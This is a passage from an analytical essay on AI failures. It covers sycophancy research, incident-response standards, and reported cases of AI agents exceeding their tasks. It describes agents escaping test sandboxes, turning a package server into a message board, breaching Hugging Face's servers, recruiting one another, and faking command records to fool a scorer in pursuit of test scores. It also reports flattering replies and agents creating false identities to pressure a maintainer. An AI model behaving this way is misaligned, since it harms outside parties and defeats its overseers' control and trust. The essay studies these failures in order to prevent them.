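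This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed. If the account is right, the cause is almost the same as in feeds, as the continuity view predicts. The repair was easier than it is for feeds, because the company could restore an earlier model for everyone at once, while a feed's users may keep following the accounts it led them to.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

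An extreme case that a company withdrew within days is weak evidence about the milder flattery that remains. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster in this set to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

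The Decoder reports that somebody asked whether it had been wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it had not been wrong, called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. Two asked participants to imagine being in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The percentages compare people who received flattering replies with those who received non-flattering ones.

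| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, had the smallest effects. The experiments measured what people intended, not whether they apologised. In the imagined conflicts, the non-flattering reply also agreed with the community that the person was in the wrong, so criticism in one group, rather than flattery in the other, may explain part of the difference.

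Participants still preferred the flattering replies. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

Later studies have more mixed results. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares two chatbots with a control group. The ordinary chatbot apparently weakened the influence of people's initial leanings, while a more flattering version had no clear effect. If so, one harm of flattery is that it removes a correction an assistant might otherwise provide. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) follows people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering model over several weeks. They felt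 good each time but became no more intellectually humble or connected to the people around them, although support from other people typically brings these benefits.

Myra Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. That would resemble the loss of skill among pilots who rarely fly by hand, but it would not be visible in a single conversation.

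### When the system can act

A chatbot can improve its ratings only through what it writes, but an agent can also improve them through its actions. Suppose a shop's customer service agent can issue refunds, and its developer trains it on customers' ratings. Giving refunds to people who are not entitled to them would raise its score at the shop's expense. The agent could do this without breaking any rule, as long as each refund stayed within its limit. This is an inference from how the training works, not a finding. There is better evidence that agents game automated tests, which is a related problem.

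The system may harm people who never rate it. A manager might give high ratings to an agent that moves meetings to suit her and inconveniences six colleagues. An assistant's replies can also harm others, even if it takes no actions. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely than others to mention the other person in a conflict or take that person's view into account. A friend who never gets an apology cannot rate the reply. Feeds can also harm people who do not use them, but an agent can do it directly, by cancelling their booking or spending their money.

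On the other hand, a single conversation, like a single plane crash, is easier to inspect than months of a personalised feed. Anyone who reads the reply about the rubbish can see at once what is wrong with it. An agent may also leave a log of its actions, such as the refund or the cancelled meeting.

The advantage is smaller for milder flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most could not tell them apart and rated both as equally helpful. One participant said that people absorbed in a task follow the same path without noticing. Requests for personal advice may also have no correct answer to compare with the reply. In that case, the bias shows only across many conversations, as when Cheng and colleagues ran 2,000 posts through each model.

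### Remedies from feeds

One proposal is to rank feeds by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this on about twenty tweets collected for each person. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other party, and hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. With so few tweets to choose from, the test gives a limited idea of what a platform could do.

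Asking people what they want can correct what their clicks suggest in a feed, but this remedy transfers badly to assistants. A thumbs-up is already a user's stated opinion, and users may prefer the flattering reply. OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might help when bad advice soon proves wrong. It would help less when users still feel good about the flattery weeks later.

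Asking users a more specific question might work better. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on a questionnaire about uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and highly sycophantic chatbots scored 2.3 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones. People can apparently recognise obvious flattery when asked about it, even if they don't notice it while working. Companies could also test directly how often a model endorses actions that most people consider wrong. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and hold back a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests looked good.

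Measures of an agent's performance have to account for the people its actions affect. The shop could check a sample of refunds against its policy, and the manager's company could ask the six colleagues. These checks take more work than counting ratings, but an agent can't pass them just by pleasing its user.

In the reranking experiment on X, moving hostile posts down had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, though a larger study might have found a small one. This is some evidence that platforms can make hostile posts less prominent without losing much engagement. Reducing flattery may be commercially harder, because participants trusted the flattering models more and were more inclined to return to them.

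User controls help people who know what they want and use the settings. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. OpenAI has promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, but somebody who enjoys agreement may use that control to get more of it. Changing the tone doesn't solve this, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had about the same effect in a neutral style as in a warm one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce the effect either. For an agent that handles a shop's refunds, a refund limit is more useful than a personality setting, and the shop should set it, because customers have little reason to.

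In one respect, outsiders can get data on assistants more easily than on feeds. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram needed Meta's cooperation. Independent researchers studying X had to pay people to change a setting or install an extension, and Gauthier and colleagues relied largely on participants' word that they had kept to their assigned feed. Anyone with access to a model can send it the same 2,000 posts and compare the answers with those of last year's version.

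Such tests miss behaviour that depends on a particular user's history. OpenAI says that memory of earlier conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Outsiders cannot see those conversations or the weights of the reward signals. To study agents, they would also need records of what the agent did and whom it affected, which belong to the companies that use the agent. The public knows about the added rating signal in GPT-4o only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

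## Agents that exceed their instructions to complete a task

An agent with tools can finish a task, or raise its score on one, by acting outside the task's limits, whereas a flattering assistant still does its assigned job of writing replies. Such an action is unauthorised if no operator or attacker asked for it. The continuity and break views differ most on this kind of failure, because autopilots and scripts had so little scope for it.

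### Bugs, misuse, attacks and unauthorised actions

In the warehouse, a fault in the order form that submits one order twice is a bug. A clerk who tells the agent to order him a television is misusing it. A supplier that hides text on its web page telling agents to buy more is carrying out an attack called prompt injection. But if the agent splits a large order in two so that neither half needs the manager's approval, the software has worked as written and nobody asked for the split.

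The remedies differ too. Programmers can correct the form, the company can discipline the clerk, and engineers can filter outside text. None of these measures would prevent the split order, but a limit on total spending would.

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies gave such failures an official name, "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. NIST, the national standards institute, wrote the document with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The document's ten practices are voluntary.

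In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, so actions caused by prompt injection do not count. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

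National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, while one that makes a payment without permission may cause only a control incident.

The word "implicit" makes the definition broad. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, probably counts only because it violated the purpose of the agent's rule, if not its wording. The definition also leaves open whether one agent's message can count as an instruction to another if both are already acting outside their tasks. That question arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

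### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. They could install software from a package server that OpenAI hosted, and this server had limited internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

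OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report trace the behaviour to training runs in May. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed online files it could not reach. It tried to get internet access through the package server, failed, and left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

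On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the server until it failed on July 4. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline, revoked their credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another route to the internet and started a new message board.

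On July 10, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. From July 11 to 13, agents used credentials like these and previously unknown flaws to run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also took more credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

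Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not yet know whose it was. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

OpenAI received the decisive alert on July 19, when agents were attacking its own research systems. It linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day and publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

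| Event | Date | Days before OpenAI's July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the package server | May 12 | 68 |
| First unintended internet access through the server | May 26 | 54 |
| Alert after which the run continued | June 27 | 22 |
| Internet access regained after the repair | July 8 | 11 |
| First commands on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 8 |

OpenAI says that the monitors it had in place by late August, which read a model's reasoning text for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had such monitors for other work but did not run them on this test.

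### What the agents were after

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by July 13. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

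Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never posted on the board. Those that did usually had tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks had no legitimate solution.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without doing the task. Submitting that code would apparently have earned a pass, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how agents had obtained it. But some agents had found the published ExploitGym paper and assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check this too.

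Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because records of other ExploitGym runs there might contain clues. The agents were looking for a way to make cheating pass as legitimate work. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway, mostly because it might help the shared project. They were pursuing the score as a proxy objective, and the attack did not improve it.

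*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's simpler explanation, that the agent aimed to steal the test's solutions. Fortune gave a similar account in July, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This explanation overlaps with the investigators', since Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026) lists finding solutions among the less common reasons. The investigators had better evidence on this point because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, while Hugging Face reconstructed events from logs of the agents' actions. Even so, a model's reasoning text is not a reliable record of what caused its actions.

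The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they would study and could remove non-public information. They could not run the internal model that did most of the hacking. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

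The accounts also differ on dates. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 attacker actions from July 9 to 13, while OpenAI dates the breach itself to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face's count probably starts earlier because it includes preparations on a rented cloud computer that an agent had taken over on July 9; the company used logs from such a computer. Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* gives the longest span, from May to late July. Agents did use exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI found no evidence linking that activity to the July breach.

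### How one agent's message changed another's actions

The investigators found that one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents recruited others with little of their working budget left, urging them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but could reveal something about the scorer. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

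OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left the board. Another agent paused because its task did not cover attacks on outside systems. It resumed after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and in its reasoning it treated this message as authorisation. It makes more sense to apply the NIST definition to the whole group than to each agent, because no person had directed either of them. If the second agent counted as an adversarial source, the first agent's action would be classed as instructed.

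Agents also tried to disguise how they had worked. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined, the record showed one command when the computer had run a different one. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, though a skilful disguise would be harder to find. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

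OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI and the investigators may be describing different logs. Either way, the supervisor of such agents needs to know which records the agents can change.

OpenAI's training had probably encouraged both the cheating and the cooperation. It had trained models to share work through an official tool, and some learned to communicate by other means when they didn't have that tool. In another case, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its interface had no such setting. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its computer and used them to change the time. Training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one training run that contributed to the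 internal model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common.

### The UK tests

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken unauthorised actions without escaping containment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet, directed at real people and organisations.

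Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of a security alert on July 28, but the behaviour had begun on July 25. It found no resulting real-world harm.

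The 8% rate of unauthorised action comes from unusual test conditions, so it is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. The exercise was difficult, and in several runs an error in the prompt made it look as if no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI adds that these configurations are not commercially available, and that it cannot yet say how far the agents treated the events as real in their reasoning.

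The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The ten affected runs therefore provide less information than ten separate failures would.

These caveats don't imply that the rate in ordinary use is negligible. AISI's tests offer no way to estimate that rate, but if it were, for illustration, 1,000 times lower than in the tests, about one task in 12,000 would include an unauthorised action. A company whose agents did a million tasks would have about 80 such cases. Some agents also exceeded the task's limits even when they had correct instructions for solving it, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour.

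Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had also entered three real organisations' systems, during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Besides reaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took control of a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and stored files using an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. All these cases come from tests, where safeguards are often off and people later examine the logs closely, so they are weak evidence of how common such actions are elsewhere.

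### Poor engineering or a new kind of failure?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". On this continuity reading, the agents exploited ordinary negligence. Much in OpenAI's own account supports it. Until July, many agents shared one login for the package server, which connected supposedly isolated computers to the internet. OpenAI also did not run its monitors on the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

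Khlaaf's "perfectly" is too strong, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents got out by combining flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. Basic practice limits the damage from unknown flaws but cannot guarantee that none exist. Khlaaf could more safely claim that a package server with a fixed set of software and no internet connection would probably have closed the route the agents used.

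Olson objects to how people describe the incident. A popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described agent "civilizations", a conspiracy, and agents that sacrificed themselves. Olson argues that such words suggest feelings that there is no evidence for and distract from human failures at OpenAI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, similarly points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards.

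Both are right about responsibility. Recruitment, for example, requires only that one agent's message changes what another agent does next. But the behaviour is still unusual when described without dramatic language. Cools also says the system followed specific instructions, which is true only of its general method. OpenAI had told the agents to attack particular programs, which did not include Hugging Face.

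If the incident is seen as a break from past automation failures, the important facts are that the agents pooled information, recruited one another and disguised their conduct from the scorer. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

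The strongest evidence for the break view is that the agents regained internet access by a different route after OpenAI's repair in early July. Engineers had found the compromised server, blocked the known routes and revoked the agents' credentials. An ordinary script that depended on one of those routes would have stopped working, but the agents were back online within about a day of the restart. This is only one episode, though, and the repaired server still had the internet connection that made escape possible.

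Much of what the agents did was nevertheless familiar to security engineers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as what was new, and recommends the usual precautions, including narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. OpenAI likewise says least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever, but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

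The ratings in the last column of this table are the author's judgement.

| Feature of the incident | Nearest precedent | Old remedy | Does it address the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents shared one login for the package server | PocketOS's token, which reached far beyond its purpose | Separate, narrow credentials | Yes |
| The server connected the sandboxes to the internet | The Morris worm's spread through ordinary mail software | No connection, or a short list of permitted ones | Mostly, but agents may find flaws in whatever enforces the list |
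| Staff let the run continue after an alert | The 97 warning emails at Knight Capital | Clear rules on when to stop and who decides | Yes |
| Agents persisted with unsolvable tasks | The boat-racing system that circled for points | Checks on the tasks and limits on effort | Partly, because faulty tasks are hard to find |
| Agents combined unknown flaws | Human intruders | Several independent barriers, with live monitoring | Partly |
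| Agents pooled what they found | Human intruders who share tools | Separate, disposable computers for each agent | Yes, if no shared route remains |
| Agents assigned work and recruited others | Human organisations | None aimed at this | Only by blocking communication |
| One agent's message served as another's permission | Fraudulent emails to employees | Confirmation through a separate channel | Untested here |
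| Agents altered records to mislead a scorer | Volkswagen's emissions software, which people wrote | Records kept out of the program's reach | Mostly |

Most of the features that seem new in these agents have their closest precedent in people rather than machines. Past automation is therefore a poor guide to what such agents will try, and experience with human intruders is a better one. Security engineers have always had to assume that somebody will look for any weakness left unprotected, which engineers who run scripts rarely need to do. NIST and the other agencies explicitly apply this assumption to agents, advising developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

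The comparison with intruders has limits, because a company that trains agents, gives them thousands of computers and rewards them for persistence can also change them in ways that it can't change criminals. In a new test after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. Even a reduction of that size would leave some risk if one agent's discovery could still spread to hundreds of others.

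### Early tests as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that an unsuitable system would fail in minor jobs long before any organisation gave it consequential access. The first part held up well. In May, the agents exceeded their instructions when files for a spreadsheet and a protein database were missing, and the internal model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. If managers had treated those failures as a reason to stop, the attack might well not have happened.

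The second part did not hold, because the agents obtained access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. They did so during a test, before customers, managers or regulators could have refused to deploy the model. AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Early failures protect people only if the test is contained and somebody acts on the result.

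A defender of the prediction could reply that these tests removed the safeguards that make a model suitable for use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack, but it ran without the public version's protections. The incident is therefore not evidence that institutions would give consequential work to a model that behaves this way in production. But outsiders can be harmed without any such decision. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, and it learned who was responsible nine days after agents first ran commands on its servers. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the new US practices still leave victims exposed.

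OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders should pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders understood that agents were using the package server in ways nobody intended, but the run continued. The new rule would have stopped it only if the monitors had ranked the alert among the most severe and the staff had not dismissed the activity as normal for a hacking test.

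## What accident methods and incident records show about agents

Older safety fields offer methods as well as lessons, and the methods may transfer to language-model agents even where particular lessons do not. An engineer can search systematically for an agent's hazards without ever having seen an agent fail, and investigators can collect reports of what went wrong. But these methods require a description of the system and a record of its use, and people who deploy agents often have neither.

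### Two methods on one agent

Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have used on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants, starts from the parts of a system. As Rismani and colleagues describe it, an engineer lists what each part has to do, how it could fail, what would follow, why it might happen and how anyone would notice. She scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale as running the other way, but an easily noticed failure would then look more urgent.)

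Suppose the warehouse manager analyses her ordering agent this way, with invented scores.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Nobody updates them at the weekend | Repeated orders | 4 | 7 | 5 | 140 |
| Email tool | A supplier treats a question as an order | Unwanted delivery | 5 | 2 | 9 | 90 |
| Order form | It reports an error after accepting an order | The agent orders again | 4 | 3 | 6 | 72 |
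| Model | It outputs 1,000 boxes instead of 100 | Overfull warehouse | 6 | 2 | 3 | 36 |

She would deal with the stock records first. But multiplying the scores can mislead her. A corrupted customer database could ruin the business, yet its scores of 10, 1 and 9 multiply to 90, the same as a misprinted label with scores of 3, 6 and 5.

System-theoretic process analysis, a newer method, starts from the losses people want to avoid, without estimating their likelihood. The manager might list wasted money and empty shelves. She then draws a diagram showing each controller, what it controls, and what information it gets back. She controls the agent through instructions and approvals, and the agent controls the stock by ordering. The agent learns what is on the shelves from the stock records, and she learns what it has ordered from its summaries.

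For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. The action may be missing when needed, harmful in the circumstances, badly timed, or too long or too short. Finally, she works out what could cause each unsafe action.

| Control action | When it is unsafe | How that could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent orders paper | Another order is already on its way | The records count boxes on shelves and leave out boxes in transit |
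| Manager approves an order | It is half of a larger order | Each request reaches her alone, without a running total |
| Manager pauses the agent | The orders have already gone out | The agent's summary arrives only on Monday |

All three problems in this table come from missing feedback. Nothing has broken, so a search for broken parts could easily miss them. The manager can supply the feedback with a list of outstanding orders, a running total and a daily summary.

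The first method works for an agent's tools and records, but it can't be completed for the model, because nobody can list everything a language model does. The second has a similar problem if the agent can run any program, since the list of control actions is then endless. But the list of losses stays short, and for each loss the manager can ask which accounts and tools could cause it. So the second method probably suits agents better, at least where they have broad access.

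### What practitioners thought

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning as part of their work. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each of two methods, with a car tyre as the example for one and a surgical technique for the other, then asked how the method might apply to a system the interviewee had assessed.

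The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. Many thought that the first didn't adequately cover the people and setting around a system. They preferred the second in this respect, although some warned that feedback loops oversimplify social life. Participants also questioned how either method would work for a language model with no defined use or with many uses.

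Several practical objections to these methods would apply to agents too. One research scientist said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system. Another said a risk might be 10% or 90% likely and nobody would know which, so a score from 1 to 10 means little. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and others said product teams are rewarded for launching products.

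The interviews recorded first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of them at large companies. Nobody used the methods on a real product and counted the hazards they found. The interviews therefore show that practitioners would welcome such methods, but not whether the methods work.

The objection about undefined uses is weaker for an agent with a particular job. The developer of a general model can't foresee its use in the warehouse, but the manager knows her suppliers, her budget and the agent's accounts. She is better placed to do the analysis, as long as the developer tells her how the model tends to fail.

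### Reliability as something to measure

An analysis on paper identifies what could go wrong, but engineers need tests to find out how dependable an agent is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Narayanan, Kapoor and others, 2026) applies ideas from safety-critical engineering to this question. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, cites it for the finding that agents' capability has improved faster than their consistency, robustness and predictability.

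Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is repeated. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always succeeds at the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task. If a tester runs each task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80 tasks, and the second on only about 33. A manager can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it could fail at any task.

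An agent is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change, for example when a user words a request differently or a tool returns an error. It is predictable if people can tell in advance when it will fail. Ordinary scripts are usually not at all robust but very consistent, so people used to scripts may expect an agent that passed a test yesterday to pass it today. In Kraishan's experiment, however, runs of the same task often ended differently even without any fault.

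### Near misses and the duty to report

People in aviation also learn from events in which nobody was hurt. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish them, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes identifying details. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

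Near misses are far more common than crashes, and they can show what prevented a crash. The day before the Lion Air 737's fatal flight, another crew dealt with the same fault and landed the plane safely. Knowing how they did it might have helped the next crew.

No widely adopted system of this kind exists for AI, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The laws they review mostly concern severe harm:

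| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

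New York has adopted California's definition. The clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed, if the model's behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk and did not come from a test designed to elicit it. The EU's definition leaves out near misses. The deletion at PocketOS would probably fall outside both laws, although it is the kind of event other companies could learn most from. The voluntary US practices of October 2026 define near misses but do not require anyone to report them.

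Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on the aviation system. That model only partly suits agents. A pilot usually knows when she has had a near miss, but an agent's near miss may appear only in a log that nobody reads. Protection from punishment also matters more to a pilot, who could lose her licence, than to a software company, which has more to fear from customers and lawsuits. Anonymity might ease those fears, but readers could often recognise a well-known product from the description.

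There would also be far more reports. If a company's agents attempt 10,000 forbidden actions a day and its permission limits block them all, sending each one to a database would make the interesting cases hard to find. The company could instead report every blocked action that could have had serious consequences and a random sample of the rest.

### Why some industries learned faster

Narayanan and Kapoor think transport became safer faster than social media because people can trace a crash to a product more easily than they can trace harm to a feed. The history of insurance suggests another reason. An insurer that covers many companies can compare their losses and has an incentive to prevent more. Trout and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers set up in 1894 because electricity had brought new dangers. The Closed Claims Project later pooled data on medical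 malpractice and used them to recommend practices that, according to Trout and colleagues, helped to reduce deaths sharply. Many contributors to their work are employed by insurers or brokers and would gain from a market in AI insurance, so their history is somewhat selective and leaves out the hazards that insurers charged for but did not reduce.

Agents fall between transport and social media in how easily their harms can be traced. A deleted database is usually about as easy to trace as a crash, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system, and could not restore her place. Someone in that position has never dealt with the agent and may assume that the list was long. When agents cause small harms to outsiders, companies may learn as slowly as social media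 platforms have.

### 695 reported incidents

Wang and colleagues compiled the largest of these collections from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which rely heavily on press reports and together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure or harm, or no breakdown between an agent and the people around it.

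They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those that qualified. None of the 23 required a new category.

Wang and colleagues use "agent" broadly. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the system had low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each step, as with a chatbot or voice assistant. Only the 242 high-autonomy incidents come close to language-model agents, and even these include a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot.

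An incident could belong to several of the 12 categories, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the last column is the author's judgement.

| What went wrong | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Closest older pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 38% | 38% | 38% | Employees who exceed their authority |
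| The user could not tell where information came from | 32% | 41% | 17% | None close |
| Nobody noticed an error in time | 22% | 25% | 16% | Automation bias |
| People did not know it was an AI, or in what role it acted | 13% | 14% | 10% | None close |
| The user could not easily pause or limit it | 12% | 10% | 15% | Runaway execution |
| There was no time to intervene | 9% | 1% | 22% | Runaway execution |
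| Its behaviour drifted over time | 8% | 9% | 5% | Recommenders that learn from users |
| The user came to depend on it | 8% | 11% | 2% | Loss of skill, in part |
| An old permission carried over to new work | 6% | 4% | 12% | Scripts with too much access |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over failed | 6% | 6% | 7% | Failed handovers in cockpits |
| Nobody could repair the harm | 6% | 5% | 8% | Missing backups |
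| The user could not see what it was doing | 5% | 4% | 8% | Automation surprise |

Ten of the twelve categories have a fairly close precedent. The other two concern text that passes for a person's work or for a reliable source, which autopilots and trading programs never produced. Depending on their overlap, these two cover 32% to 45% of all incidents and 17% to 27% of those involving highly autonomous systems. Most reported failures of the more autonomous systems therefore have a counterpart in older records.

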